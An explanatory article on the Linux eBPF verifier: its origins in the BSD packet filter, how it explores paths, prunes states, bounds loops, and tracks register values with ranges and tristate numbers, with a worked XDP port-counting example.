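# The Linux eBPF verifier: checking untrusted programs before they run in the kernel

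## What eBPF is and how a program reaches the kernel

eBPF is a facility of the Linux kernel for loading small programs into the kernel while it runs. The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware, the memory and every process, and code inside it works without the barriers that keep ordinary applications apart. A user writes an eBPF program, compiles it to bytecode (instructions for a simple abstract machine) and passes the bytecode to the kernel. There a static analyser called the verifier examines the program without running it, and accepts or rejects it. An accepted program becomes machine code and runs each time a chosen event occurs, such as the arrival of a network packet or a system call, which is a request from an application to the kernel.

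The name eBPF once stood for "extended Berkeley Packet Filter", and networking is still a main use. Meta has passed every packet bound for facebook.com through eBPF programs since 2017. Engineers also use eBPF to trace slow applications and enforce security rules, and Microsoft has brought it to Windows. An eBPF program runs with the kernel's privileges, so it must be checked before it starts, because a stray write could crash the machine or expose another user's data.

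### Why load code into a kernel at all

Kernel code is fast because data doesn't have to cross into a separate process, but it is hard to change. *The Packet Filter* (Mogul, Rashid and Accetta, 1987) described this problem in Unix. Every bug fix meant recompiling the kernel and rebooting, a bug was likely to crash the whole system, and debugging had to be done when nobody else was using the machine. Moving the code into a user process solved these problems but slowed packet delivery. A 128-byte packet took 5.0 milliseconds to arrive when a separate process sorted incoming packets and passed them on, compared with 2.3 milliseconds when the kernel did the sorting.

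Rolling out a changed kernel across a fleet of servers takes weeks or months, according to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024), because each server has to stop its work, reboot and go through testing again. Kernel modules (native code that an administrator adds to a running kernel) don't require a new kernel, but a bug in a module can still crash the server, and its maintainers must adapt it whenever the kernel's internal interfaces change. Some companies bypass the kernel for speed by giving a whole network card to one application, which spends processor time polling it.

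### From packet filters to eBPF

The idea of application-supplied filters goes back to 1976 and the Xerox Alto, a research computer. According to Mogul and colleagues, nobody checked those filters, because all processes on the Alto shared one address space and security did not matter there. The 1980 Unix version, later known as the CMU/Stanford packet filter, had to protect the kernel. Users wrote filters in a tiny language. Each filter pushed constants or 16-bit words from the packet onto a stack and combined them with comparisons and logical operations. An interpreter in the kernel ran the filter on each packet. Before every instruction, it checked that the instruction was valid, that the stack would not overflow or underflow, and that the packet was long enough to contain any word the instruction read.

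The language had no branches, so a filter could never run for more steps than it had instructions. Mogul and colleagues concluded that the kernel could therefore also make all those tests once, ahead of time, with one exception. Their filters could read only fixed positions in a packet, but the header of an Internet Protocol (IP) packet varies in length, so they wanted an "indirect" load whose position the filter would compute from the packet itself. The kernel could not check that position before the packet arrived. Much of what the eBPF verifier does today addresses that exception.

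In *The BSD Packet Filter*, McCanne and Jacobson (1993) added the indirect load and replaced the stack with a register machine that suited the processors of the time, with an accumulator, an index register and a small scratch memory. They reported that it evaluated filters up to 20 times faster than the original design. They also added branches, so that a filter that had recognised an IP packet did not go on to test for other kinds. A load beyond the end of the packet still stopped the filter at run time, and the kernel discarded the packet. The kernel now made the other safety checks when it received the filter.

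That load-time checker was about forty lines long. A version survives in NetBSD's *bpf_filter.c* (2003). Without it, according to a comment there, "a bogus program could easily crash the system." The function goes through the instructions once, checking that every jump goes forward and lands inside the program, that scratch-memory positions exist, that no instruction divides by a constant zero, and that the last instruction is a return. Because jumps only go forward, a filter of *n* instructions executes at most *n* of them and always terminates.

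The NetBSD check is only forty lines long, but it contains a mistake. It tests the scratch-memory position when an instruction stores or loads the accumulator, but not when an instruction stores or loads the index register, although all four instructions use the same small array. A filter that stored the index register at position 1000 would have passed the check and overwritten kernel memory.

Linux adopted the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF) in 1997, in kernel version 2.1.75, according to the news site LXer. A program can attach a filter to any of its network sockets with one call, provided the filter passes the kernel's check, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Linux Socket Filtering aka Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF)*. In 2012, Linux extended the use of these filters from packets to system calls. Seccomp lets a process restrict its own system calls with a filter that reads the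 call's number and returns an action, such as allowing the call or killing the thread. Because the reads a filter could make now depended on its purpose, Linux ran a second, seccomp-specific checker after the ordinary one, as the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* explains.

Extended BPF arrived in Linux 3.18 in December 2014. Its designers wanted programmers to write in a restricted form of C, and wanted each bytecode instruction to correspond to about one instruction of a modern processor. The two 32-bit registers became ten 64-bit ones plus a frame pointer, and programs gained the ability to call kernel functions and to keep data between runs. (The kernel now translates old filters into the new format behind the scenes. Gbadamosi and colleagues insist that the design owes nothing to the older machine and took over its name only for familiarity.)

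The wider registers changed the checking problem more than anything else in this history. A classic filter never handles an address; it names a byte offset in the packet or a slot in the scratch memory, and the interpreter makes the access. An eBPF register can hold a kernel address, and the program may add to that address and read or write through it. The verifier therefore has to establish, for every register at every point in the program, whether it contains a pointer, what it points to and how far from there the program may access memory. Yu (2026) shows in *Evolution of Value Tracking in the BPF Verifier* that the verifier in Linux 3.18 tracked only constants. A program could ask a kernel function to fill an 8-byte buffer if the length was the literal number 8, but the verifier treated a length read from memory as unknown. In Linux 3.19, packet loads still went through the old run-time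 test.

### The machine and the way in

The eBPF machine has eleven 64-bit registers, r0 to r10. Register r0 receives the result of a function call and holds the program's return value when it exits, r1 to r5 carry arguments to functions, and r6 to r9 keep their contents across a call. Register r10 is read-only and points to a 512-byte stack. The instructions include arithmetic, loads and stores, jumps, calls, an exit, and atomic operations for memory that several processors use at once. When a program starts, only r1 and r10 hold usable values. Register r1 points to the context, a small structure that describes the event.

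An eBPF program stores data that must outlast a single run in a map, a kernel data structure such as an array or a hash table that both eBPF programs and ordinary applications can read and write. It interacts with the rest of the kernel by calling helpers, which are kernel functions that provide a fixed interface for eBPF programs. The program's type determines which helpers it can call, what its context contains, what its return value means and where it can run. For example, an XDP program runs in the network driver before the kernel's network code processes the packet, and its return value determines whether the packet continues or is dropped.

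An eBPF program is normally written in C. The Clang compiler compiles it into an object file containing bytecode and type information in a compact format called BTF (BPF Type Format). A loader, most often the library libbpf, reads the file and makes several `bpf` system calls. It first creates the maps. For each map, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a number that a process uses to refer to a kernel object, and the program's bytecode refers to the map by that number. The loader then submits the bytecode with the `BPF_PROG_LOAD` command, and the verifier starts.

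Gbadamosi and colleagues, who describe Linux 6.7, divide what follows into four passes. The verifier first builds a control-flow graph, which shows which instructions can follow which, and rejects programs with unreachable instructions. In the second pass, it simulates the program instruction by instruction along every path that could occur, following both outcomes of any branch it cannot predict. It does nearly all its safety reasoning in this pass. The third pass rewrites and optimises the bytecode, in which each map's descriptor has by then been replaced with the map's real address. In the fourth, the just-in-time (JIT) compiler produces native machine code. On a machine without a JIT compiler, an interpreter runs the bytecode instead.

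The loader gets back either an error or a file descriptor for the program. It then uses the descriptor in another call, `BPF_LINK_CREATE`, to attach the program to a hook. A program attached to the network interface `eth0`, for example, runs for every packet there. If the loader exits and its descriptors close, the kernel detaches the program and frees it, unless someone has pinned the objects to a special file system that keeps them in the kernel.

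### What the verifier promises

For the kernel version they studied, Gbadamosi and colleagues list eight properties that an accepted program should have:

- Every memory access stays inside a region open to the program, and none touches memory after its release.
- A pointer to one type of kernel object never passes for a pointer to another.
- The program gives back every lock, allocation and reference to a kernel object before it exits.
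- No kernel address reaches memory that applications can read, and the program reads no part of its stack that it has not written.
- Changes to kernel state go through helpers that synchronise access, so that they cannot collide with changes from elsewhere.
- The program ends. If the verifier has not shown this within a fixed budget of simulated instructions, it rejects the program.
- The program never holds two locks at once, which rules out the usual deadlock, where two programs each wait for the other's lock.
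- The program respects whatever the surrounding kernel code takes for granted at that hook. Developers have to write these rules into the verifier by hand each time they add a hook.

Gbadamosi and colleagues use the words "aims" and "endeavors" for several of these, and their caution is justified because the verifier is complicated and has had bugs. Some rules also depend on who loads the program. For example, the Linux kernel documentation describes a "secure" mode that forbids pointer arithmetic so that kernel addresses do not leak to unprivileged users.

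All eight rules concern the kernel's integrity, not the program's purpose. An XDP program that discards every incoming packet is safe by these rules, even though it cuts the machine off from the network. The verifier also does not check for data races in the program's own maps. If two processors add one to the same counter at the same moment, a count can be lost, but Gbadamosi and colleagues explain that this is outside the verifier's scope because it does not harm the kernel.

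### Why the verifier refuses some safe programs

No algorithm can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe. The core of the proof is Alan Turing's, from 1936. Suppose a checker *H* could always tell whether a program eventually stops. Then someone could write a program *D* that runs *H* on *D*'s own text, loops forever if *H* returns "stops", and stops if *H* returns "loops". Either answer is wrong, so *H* cannot exist. A perfect checker for memory safety cannot exist either. If a program *P* makes no bad memory access, appending a write to a forbidden address produces a program that is unsafe exactly if *P* stops, so a perfect safety checker could be used to build *H*. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

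These theorems apply only to machines with unlimited memory. An eBPF program has eleven registers, 512 bytes of stack and maps of finite size, so a checker could in principle go through all its states. But the stack alone has 2^4096 possible states, far too many to check while a program is waiting to load.

The kernel gets around this problem in two ways. First, it restricts the programs. Classic BPF allowed only forward jumps, so its programs always terminated. eBPF has since allowed loops that the verifier can show will end, but it still limits how much work the check can take. Second, the kernel gives up on exact answers. The verifier accepts a program only if it can show that the program is safe, so it rejects some safe programs too. These are called false rejections.

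To show anything about a program without running it on every input, the verifier computes with sets of values instead of single values. An abstract domain is a compact way to describe such sets, together with rules for computing on the descriptions. The simplest useful one is the range, which stores the lowest and the highest value. Here it is at work on three instructions, where r2 points to a byte of a packet:

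```
r1 = *(u8 *)(r2 + 0)    // any byte:          0 to 255
r1 &= 0xf               // keep low 4 bits:   0 to 15
r1 <<= 2                // multiply by 4:     0 to 60
```

After the third line, r1 can hold sixteen values, the multiples of four from 0 to 60. The range 0 to 60 contains sixty-one numbers, so it includes forty-five that never occur. These extra numbers don't compromise safety, because the range still includes every value that can occur. An analysis is sound if this is true of all its descriptions. For the verifier as a whole, soundness means that every program it accepts is safe by its rules.

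Precision is how closely the description fits the possible values. If the domain had no rule for the masking in the second line, it would have to keep the range 0 to 255 there and would get 0 to 1020 after the shift. That range is sound but imprecise. If the program then read four bytes at offset r1 in a 64-byte buffer, the verifier would reject the read even though it can never leave the buffer. A faulty rule that ignored the shift and left the range at 0 to 15 would be unsound. The verifier would accept a one-byte read at offset r1 in a 16-byte buffer, but a packet with the right first byte would send the read to offset 60, giving the program access to kernel memory outside the buffer.

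Yu recounts that the Linux verifier has both accepted unsafe programs and rejected safe ones. In version 4.9, a program could compare a number once as unsigned and once as signed, after which the verifier recorded a range of 0 to 1 for a register that might contain −8. A write at that offset landed before the start of the intended memory. Before version 5.7, the verifier rejected a program that had correctly checked that a length was between 0 and 64, because the program tested the lower half of a register and the verifier tracked ranges only for the whole register.

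### A program to follow through the checks

The three instructions come from the real task of reading a TCP connection's destination port from an IPv4 packet. The port comes just after the IPv4 header, so a program must first compute the header's length, which is stored in the low four bits of the packet's first byte, in units of four bytes. McCanne and Jacobson used this as their example of an indirect load, and Yu opens with the same filter in eBPF notation. The program below is an XDP version that counts packets by destination port.

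```c
struct {
    __uint(type, BPF_MAP_TYPE_ARRAY);
    __uint(max_entries, 65536);
    __type(key, __u32);
    __type(value, __u64);
} port_count SEC(".maps");

SEC("xdp")
int count_ports(struct xdp_md *ctx)
{
    __u8 *data = (void *)(long)ctx->data;
    __u8 *end  = (void *)(long)ctx->data_end;

    if (data + 34 > end)               /* Ethernet 14 + IPv4 20 */
        return XDP_PASS;
    if (data[12] != 0x08 || data[13] != 0x00 || data[23] != 6)
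        return XDP_PASS;               /* not IPv4, or not TCP */

    __u64 len = data[14];              /* first byte of IPv4 header */
    len &= 0xf;
    len <<= 2;                         /* header length in bytes */

    __u8 *tcp = data + 14 + len;
    if (tcp + 4 > end)                 /* is the port inside the packet? */
        return XDP_PASS;

    __u32 port = tcp[2] << 8 | tcp[3];
    __u64 *count = bpf_map_lookup_elem(&port_count, &port);
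    if (count)
        __sync_fetch_and_add(count, 1);
    return XDP_PASS;
}
```

The pointers `data` and `end` mark the start of the packet and the first byte after it. The program skips packets that are not TCP over IPv4, computes the header length, and adds that length and the 14 bytes of the Ethernet header to the packet pointer. It then compares the result with the end of the packet, reads the two-byte port number, and looks up the counter for that port. The program always returns `XDP_PASS`, which lets the packet continue.

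The 1993 filter's interpreter checked each load against the packet length at run time. Here the programmer has written the check, in the line that compares `tcp + 4` with `end`, and the verifier confirms that no path reaches the two reads without it. If the programmer deletes that line, the program does not load. The kernel adds no check at run time, and this is how eBPF handles the load that Mogul and colleagues had set aside as impossible to check in advance.

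The verifier would reject this program without the test of `count`, even though the program would still be safe. The array has an entry for each of the 65,536 possible port numbers, so the lookup cannot fail. But the verifier gives the result of any such lookup the type "pointer to a map value, or null", according to the Linux kernel documentation, and allows no access through the pointer until the program has compared it with null.

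The program also has a bug that the verifier will not catch. A router may split a large packet into fragments, and only the first fragment contains the TCP header. When the program processes a later fragment, it reads two bytes of payload data as a port number and increments the wrong counter. McCanne and Jacobson's complete filter rejects later fragments before it looks for the port. This program lacks that check, but the verifier still accepts it because the two bytes lie inside the packet.

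## Exploring every path and proving that the program ends

To check a program's control flow, the verifier walks through the instructions depth first without simulating them, following every jump to its target. It marks each instruction as discovered when it reaches it, and as finished once it has explored every instruction that can follow. It rejects the program if a jump leads outside the program or if an instruction is still unmarked at the end, which means it is unreachable. Classic BPF tolerated unreachable instructions, according to the Linux kernel documentation.

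The same walk finds loops. A jump to an instruction that the verifier has discovered but not yet finished is a back edge, which means the path has returned to an earlier point. Up to Linux 5.2, the verifier rejected every program with a back edge, and it still does for unprivileged users. In the first eBPF kernels, no instruction could therefore run twice, and because the kernel also capped programs at 4,096 instructions, no run could execute more than that. Programmers who needed a loop had the compiler unroll it by copying the body once for every round. As eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF* explains, this works only if the compiler knows the number of rounds in advance, and it makes the program longer. A loop with a twenty-instruction body could be unrolled for only about two hundred rounds before reaching the 4,096-instruction limit.

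### Following each path to its exit

The verifier then simulates the program, keeping a state that records the type and possible values of every register and stack slot, and updating it after each instruction. At a conditional jump whose outcome it cannot predict, it copies the state, puts the copy for the jump's target on a pile of pending work, and continues with the next instruction. When a path reaches an exit, the verifier takes the newest copy off the pile and continues from there, or accepts the program if the pile is empty. It rejects the program at the first error on any path.

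The packet counter `count_ports` makes six tests: two against the end of the packet, three on header bytes, and one on the result of the map lookup. If any test fails, the program goes straight to its return statement, so the six tests produce only seven paths. The number of paths grows much faster when both outcomes of each test lead to the next test. In that case, N tests produce 2^N paths, which is over a billion for 30 tests.

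### When one state covers another

The verifier avoids most of this growth through state pruning. In a 2025 talk reported in Tux Machines' *Kernel* (2026), Mahé Tardy and Paul Chaignon presented pruning as the main mechanism that lets the verifier finish in a reasonable time. The verifier saves a copy of the current state at chosen instructions, mainly jump targets. When another path reaches one of these instructions, the verifier compares the new state with those saved there. If a saved state covers the new one, the verifier stops exploring the new path.

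One state covers another if it describes every situation that the other describes. Suppose the verifier has shown that the rest of the program is safe for any r1 from 0 to 60. A second path that reaches the same point with r1 between 0 and 15 must also be safe. If the paths arrive in the opposite order, the verifier has to check the wider range separately. For packet pointers, the new state must guarantee at least as many readable bytes as the saved one. The verifier compares all registers and stack slots, and if any comparison fails, it continues checking the path.

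The verifier also uses a saved state for pruning only after it has explored every branch that descends from that state. It keeps a count of the unexplored branches for each saved state, and the count must reach zero first. Otherwise, it could skip a path by relying on a check that later fails. Errors in comparing states can likewise make it skip unsafe paths, and several have let unsafe programs into the kernel.

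Comparing everything would prune very little, because states often differ in ways that have no effect on the rest of the program. The kernel documentation illustrates this with a program of six instructions:

```
0: call bpf_get_prandom_u32()   // random number in r0
1: r1 = 0
2: if r0 == 0 goto +1
3: r0 = 1
4: r0 = r1
5: exit
```

Two paths reach instruction 4, one with r0 = 1 and the other with r0 = 0. Neither state initially covers the other, but the difference doesn't matter because instruction 4 overwrites r0 without reading it. The verifier detects this with liveness marks. In Linux 6.17, each time an instruction reads a register or stack slot, the verifier passes a read mark back through the chain of earlier saved states until it meets an instruction that wrote the value. When the first path has reached its exit, the saved state at instruction 4 has a read mark for r1 but none for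 r0. The verifier deletes r0 from the saved state, and the second path then matches. Similarly, no earlier value matters at the end of `count_ports`, where the compiler normally lets all the returns share two last instructions that set r0 and exit.

When the verifier prunes a path, that path never reaches the later instructions that would have read its registers, so the verifier has to copy the read marks from the matching saved state back onto it. Suppose it didn't, and a path passed through a saved state C with r1 = 0 before the verifier pruned it. C would then seem not to depend on r1, although a later instruction reads it. If another path reached the same instruction as C with r1 = 1, the verifier would match it to C and skip the r1 = 1 case without ever having checked it.

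A value that the program reads later may still be irrelevant to safety, so since Linux 5.3 the verifier has also used precision marks. It marks a number when a check depends on it, which happens when the program adds the number to a pointer, passes it to a helper as a length, or uses it in a comparison whose outcome the verifier predicted. The verifier then goes back through the instructions it has processed and marks the registers the number came from. When it compares two states, it ignores the values of unmarked numbers. In `count_ports`, the header length `len` gets a mark because the program adds it to the packet pointer, but the port number does not because the lookup accepts any key.

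How much these marks matter shows up in a program that builds a number bit by bit. Here r2 points to packet bytes that the program may read, and r3 starts at zero:

```
r1 = *(u8 *)(r2 + 0)
if r1 == 0 goto +1
r3 += 1
r1 = *(u8 *)(r2 + 1)
if r1 == 0 goto +1
r3 += 2
r1 = *(u8 *)(r2 + 2)
if r1 == 0 goto +1
r3 += 4
```

Each further group of three instructions adds the next power of two, so after N groups r3 can hold 2^N different values. If the program then stores r3 in a map, r3 has no precision mark, the paths merge after the tests, and the verifier processes roughly 3N instructions. If the program instead ends with three instructions that add r3 to a pointer, read a byte there and exit, every value of r3 is a separate case. The verifier processes the first group once, the second twice, the third four times and so on, and it processes the ending 2^N times. The total is 3(2^N − 1) + 3·2^N instructions,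 which is 45 for three groups, 6,141 for ten, 786,429 for seventeen and 1,572,861 for eighteen.

### The budget and the other limits

The verifier stops after processing one million instructions, so the seventeen-group program passes and the eighteen-group program, which is only three instructions longer, fails. An instruction counts toward this limit each time the verifier simulates it. The limit therefore applies to the work of checking a program, which can be much larger or smaller than the work of running it.

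| Limit | Value | Linux version |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a program | 4,096 | 3.18 |
| The same, for privileged users | 1,000,000 | 5.2 |
| Instructions processed during the check | 32,768 | 3.18 |
| | 131,072 | 4.14 |
| | 1,000,000 | 5.2 |
| Tail calls in one run | 33 | 4.2 |
| Active function frames, including the main one | 8 | 4.16 |
| Rounds in one `bpf_loop` call | 8,388,608 | 5.17 |

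Since Linux 4.16, eBPF programs can contain their own functions. Calls can nest at most eight frames deep, which keeps the stack small. The limit also rules out recursion, because simulating a function that calls itself would take the verifier past the eighth frame.

Unlike a function call, a tail call passes control to another eBPF program and never returns. The verifier checks each program separately, with a separate budget. It cannot determine from one program where a chain of tail calls will lead, and a program may even tail-call itself. So the kernel counts tail calls while the programs run. After 33 of them, the next one fails, and the program continues with the instruction after the call.

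### Loops that the verifier simulates

Linux 5.3 allowed privileged users to load programs with loops, provided that the verifier could reach the end of each loop by simulation. Developers call these bounded loops. The verifier has no formula for the number of rounds. It just goes round until the exit condition holds. Take a loop that adds up the numbers below some constant K:

```
r1 = 0
r2 += r1
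r1 += 1
if r1 < K goto -3
```

In every round the verifier tracks the exact value of r1 and can predict the jump. It marks r1 as precise when it does so, which means the state in one round never covers the state in the next, and the verifier processes about 3K instructions for K rounds. With K = 100,000, the loop uses 300,000 of the million instructions allowed. With K = 350,000, it would need 1,050,000, so the verifier rejects it. The limit for this loop is a little over 333,000 rounds.

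When the verifier follows a loop that never ends, it reports an infinite loop if the state returns to exactly what it was earlier on the same path. If the state keeps changing, the verifier eventually reaches its instruction limit and rejects the program.

Most rejected loops do end, though. The verifier rejects them because it can't narrow down the number of iterations. eBPF Docs describes an XDP program that scans a packet and uses the IP header's length field as the number of iterations. That field has sixteen bits, so the verifier has to consider up to 65,535 iterations, or 1.3 million instructions if the loop body has twenty. Real packets on an ordinary network are rarely longer than 1,500 bytes, but nothing in the program guarantees that. eBPF Docs suggests copying the length into a variable and capping it at 100 before the loop starts. The verifier then has to check only a few thousand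 instructions, but the program ignores everything after the first hundred bytes.

### Loops that the kernel ends at run time

For longer loops, kernel developers moved part of the guarantee that a program ends out of the verifier and into helper functions. An early one, `bpf_for_each_map_elem` in Linux 5.13, calls a function from the eBPF program once for every element of a map. The more general `bpf_loop` followed in 5.17. *A different approach to BPF loops* (Corbet, 2021) presented Joanne Koong's proposal for `bpf_loop` as a way to make it easier for one type of loop to pass the verifier.

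The program passes `bpf_loop` a number of rounds, a function to call in each round, and a pointer to data that the rounds share. Compiled kernel code counts the rounds. The verifier has to show that the function is safe to call repeatedly, but it doesn't have to simulate every call. The program may compute the number of rounds while it runs, so the kernel also checks that number at run time. The kernel code that replaces a `bpf_loop` call starts by comparing the requested number with the maximum of 8,388,608, and returns an error if it is too large.

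Open-coded iterators, which arrived in Linux 6.4, let programmers keep the loop body in place instead of moving it into a separate function. A program creates an iterator, say over the numbers 2 to 4, asks for the next element until it gets a null pointer, and then destroys the iterator. The verifier checks two outcomes at each request for an element. It first assumes null and checks the rest of the program after the loop. Then it assumes an element and checks the body until the path returns to the same request. If the new state fits inside the one from the previous visit, another round cannot produce anything new, so the verifier stops there regardless of how many times the loop would run.

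This reasoning breaks the rule that a saved state needs a finished history, because the verifier is still inside the loop when it makes the comparison. The exception is justified because the kernel function that supplies the elements must eventually return null, which the verifier assumes. The comparison also has to be stricter. Liveness and precision marks are incomplete until a path has ended, so the verifier ignores them here and compares the values of all registers. Nakryiko (2024) records in the notes to a merged set of kernel changes that comparing ranges is still safe here, so the values don't need to be identical.

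Strict comparison can make a loop with its own counter fail verification. If the counter starts at 0 and grows by one each round, the verifier may track it as 1, then 2, then 3, and the states never converge. One Linux kernel test avoids this by initialising the counter from a global variable that contains zero. The verifier treats the variable's value as unknown, and an unknown number plus one is still unknown, so the states converge and the loop passes.

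Ordinary C loops still had to be rewritten to fit this pattern. The news site LWN quotes Alexei Starovoitov, an eBPF maintainer, complaining that "every 'for' in normal C code needs an equivalent monster macro". He added an instruction called `may_goto` to Linux 6.9. In the kernel commit that introduced it, the developers describe it as an instruction that does nothing until the kernel has to end the program. C programmers use it through the `cond_break` macro, which can go in any `for` or `while` loop. The verifier treats it like an iterator. At each `may_goto` the loop may continue or stop, and both outcomes must be safe. At run time, a hidden counter on the program's stack starts at 8,388,608 and drops by one at each `may_goto`, and the loop ends when the counter reaches zero.

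Counting rounds doesn't reliably limit a loop's running time, since one round may take a nanosecond or a millisecond, so Linux 6.15 added a time limit. According to a comment in the Linux kernel source, the hidden counter now starts at 65,535 and a second stack slot holds a starting time. When the counter runs out, the program calls a kernel function that reads the clock. The first call records the time and refills the counter. Later calls refill it unless a quarter of a second has passed, in which case the loop ends. *Adding KASAN support to eBPF* (Lothoré, 2026) shows the compiled function, which compares the elapsed time with 249,999,999 nanoseconds and reports a violation if it is greater.

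When `may_goto` cuts a loop short, the program continues as if the loop had finished normally. This is safe for the kernel because the verifier has already checked the code that follows, including the release of any locks or references. But the result may be wrong. For example, a program adding up a list will have the sum of only part of it, and its output won't show this unless the programmer tests for this case.

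### Finite programs that run too long

All these loops end, but some can run for a very long time. The function that a program passes to `bpf_loop` can itself call `bpf_loop`. Each call allows up to 8,388,608 rounds, so two nested calls allow about 7 × 10^13. At one nanosecond per round, the program would run for nineteen and a half hours. With a third level, it would run for almost 19,000 years, and the verifier would still have checked only a few dozen instructions. Researchers have used nested loops to stall a real kernel.

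Even a one-second run would be a serious problem on a busy server, because the scheduler cannot give the processor to another task while a network program such as `count_ports` is running. The `may_goto` timer limits only the loops that use it. Each active function also has its own counter and starting time, so a function called inside a timed loop gets a new allowance, and nested functions can together run for much longer than a quarter of a second.

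The kernel cannot simply stop a program that has run for too long, because the program may hold a lock that other processors are waiting for or a reference that keeps a kernel object in memory. The kernel cleans up after a process that ends, but an eBPF program has to release everything itself, and the verifier checks only that it does so on its normal paths.

A compiler can make an early stop safe by supplying the missing cleanup code. Song (2026), in *BPF*, presented work on exceptions for eBPF, prompted largely by the Rust language, whose compiler already generates code to release a function's resources when an error interrupts it. LLVM 23, the compiler framework behind Clang, puts such code for eBPF programs into a separate section of the object file. The kernel function `bpf_unwind()` can then exit the active functions one after another. The verifier also checks the cleanup code. A kernel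 could in principle also use this machinery on a program that exceeds a time limit.

An eBPF program currently has to finish in the context where it started. Kumar Kartikeya Dwivedi instead wants to let programmers write eBPF programs as coroutines, functions that can suspend themselves and resume later, as Tux Machines' *LWN on Linux Kernel, BPF, and Power Management and Scheduling* (2026) reports. His example is collecting a stack trace, the list of functions active at some moment. The kernel's half should be recorded immediately, but the application's half takes less work to collect just before the kernel returns to the application. Today a programmer has to split this task across several functions. The work is experimental. Coroutines would make long tasks easier to write, but a coroutine suspends only where its programmer chose, so they would not stop a program that never yields.

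### DOOM under an unmodified verifier

*DOOM in the kernel, or fibers in eBPF* (ayles, September 2026) describes how to run the 1993 computer game DOOM in eBPF, although the rules so far suggest that eBPF suits only small programs. The game runs under the same limits: a 512-byte stack, eight frames, no recursion, and loops whose end the verifier must be able to establish. The kernel is unmodified and uses its standard verifier and JIT compiler. An ordinary application supplies the game's data file and keyboard input, while the game logic and drawing run inside the kernel. Each run of the eBPF program computes one step of the game and the complete picture.

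*Flying the nest* (Kiss, 2024) describes an earlier port of DOOM to BPF bytecode that avoided the obstacle. It ran in user space, on a virtual machine that Kiss and colleagues had built, so it did not have to pass the Linux verifier.

ayles began by trimming the game by hand, and then tried an interpreter. An interpreter reads the instructions of another program from memory and carries them out in a loop. This gets around the verifier's limits because the verifier checks only the interpreter. The game becomes data, and its length, its loops and its recursion no longer count against any budget. The interpreter was slow, however, so ayles wrote a compiler called BPF Capsule, which turns C, C++ or Rust programs into bytecode of a shape that the verifier accepts. ayles describes this shape in terms of "regions and fibers". A fiber is generally a thread of execution that keeps its own call stack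 in memory and gives up control at points fixed in its code. Functions compiled in this way can nest more deeply than eight frames, because their calls no longer use the machine's own stack.

The oldest kernel that BPF Capsule supports is Linux 5.15, which lacks `bpf_loop`, iterators and `may_goto`, so the method cannot depend on any of them. Bounded loops, map iteration and tail calls were apparently enough. The evidence comes from the project's own author, who ran the programs on two processor families. However, the code is public, and anyone with a supported kernel and a copy of the game's data can repeat the test.

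Games in the kernel have no practical use, as ayles admits, and DOOM served as a stress test. It shows that the verifier restricts a program's form and the length of a single run, but barely limits what eBPF programs can compute. A task that is too long for one run can store its progress in a map and continue at the next event. The same memory rules apply to DOOM as to any other program, so it should be no more able to overwrite the kernel than `count_ports` is. But people can no longer count on eBPF programs being small enough to read and understand. BPF Capsule also runs the SQLite database and the standard interpreters for Lua and Python, and scripts in both languages already inspect live packets at the XDP hook. The verifier checks the interpreter but not the scripts, which reach the kernel as data.

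## Working out what values a register can hold

As the verifier follows a path, it describes each number in a register both as a range and bit by bit. Kernel developers call the bit-by-bit description a tristate number, or tnum, because it records every bit as 0, 1 or unknown.

The kernel stores a tnum as two 64-bit words, a value and a mask. A 1 in the mask marks an unknown bit, and where the mask has a 0, the value gives the bit. No bit may be 1 in both words. A number n fits the tnum exactly when `(n & ~mask) == value`. The pattern 1x0x, with x for an unknown bit, has value 8 and mask 5, and it stands for 8, 9, 12 and 13.

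In `count_ports`, `len` starts as a byte from the packet, so its lower eight bits are unknown and the other 56 are 0. Its tnum therefore has value 0 and mask 255. The instruction `len &= 0xf` clears the upper four unknown bits, which reduces the mask to 15. The next instruction shifts the value and mask left by two bits, so the header length has value 0, mask 60 (111100 in binary) and range 0 to 60. Because the last two bits are known to be 0, the tnum excludes the 45 numbers in that range that aren't multiples of four.

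### Adding when some bits are unknown

Addition is harder than masking or shifting because an unknown bit can cause a carry into a bit that was known. Suppose the program adds 14, the length of the Ethernet header, to `len`. The constant 14 is a tnum with value 14 and mask 0. Edamana, Kurur and Cheramangalath (2026), in *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq*, reproduce the kernel's addition function, which takes these steps for two tnums a and b:

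```
sm    = a.mask + b.mask          60 + 0         =  60   0111100
sv    = a.value + b.value         0 + 14        =  14   0001110
sigma = sm + sv                  60 + 14        =  74   1001010
chi   = sigma ^ sv               74 ^ 14        =  68   1000100
mu    = chi | a.mask | b.mask    68 | 60 | 0    = 124   1111100
value = sv & ~mu                 14 & ~124      =   2   0000010
mask  = mu                                        124   1111100
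```

Here `sv` is the smallest possible sum, with every unknown bit at 0, and `sigma` is the largest. The exclusive-or in `chi` marks the positions where they differ. One of these is bit 6 (counting from 0 on the right), which was 0 in both inputs but may receive a carry. However, the smallest and largest sums, 14 and 74, agree in bits 3, 4 and 5, even though those bits vary among the sums in between. For example, bit 3 is 1 in both 14 and 74 but 0 in 18. The function therefore also marks every bit that was unknown in either input.

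The result has value 2 and mask 124, so it represents the numbers of the form 4n + 2 from 2 to 126. The Linux kernel documentation uses the same calculation to explain how the verifier checks alignment. On most systems the packet starts two bytes after a multiple of four. Adding 4n + 2 to that address gives a multiple of four, so a program may read four-byte words there even on a processor that requires aligned reads.

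Edamana and colleagues proved that this addition is optimal, meaning that no sound rule could return a tighter tnum. Multiplication is less exact. For example, in 3 times x1, the second factor is 1 or 3, so the product is 3 or 9. Before Linux 6.18, the kernel treated the factor's one unknown bit as two separate unknown bits in the partial product, although the two must be equal, and so it got xxx1, which stands for eight numbers. Edamana and colleagues wrote the current rule, which computes the running total once with the unknown bit at 0 and once with it at 1, keeps the bits on which the totals agree, and marks the rest unknown. For this product it returns x0x1, which stands for four numbers. For eight-bit values, the new rule finds the best possible tnum in 76% of cases, compared with 22% for the old one.

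### Why the verifier needs ranges as well

The tnum for `14 + len` allows thirty-two numbers, but the sum has only sixteen possible values. Adding 14 to both ends of the range for `len` gives a range of 14 to 74. That range also includes numbers the sum can't equal, but exactly sixteen numbers in it have the form 4n + 2 that the tnum allows, so the two descriptions together give the exact set of possible values.

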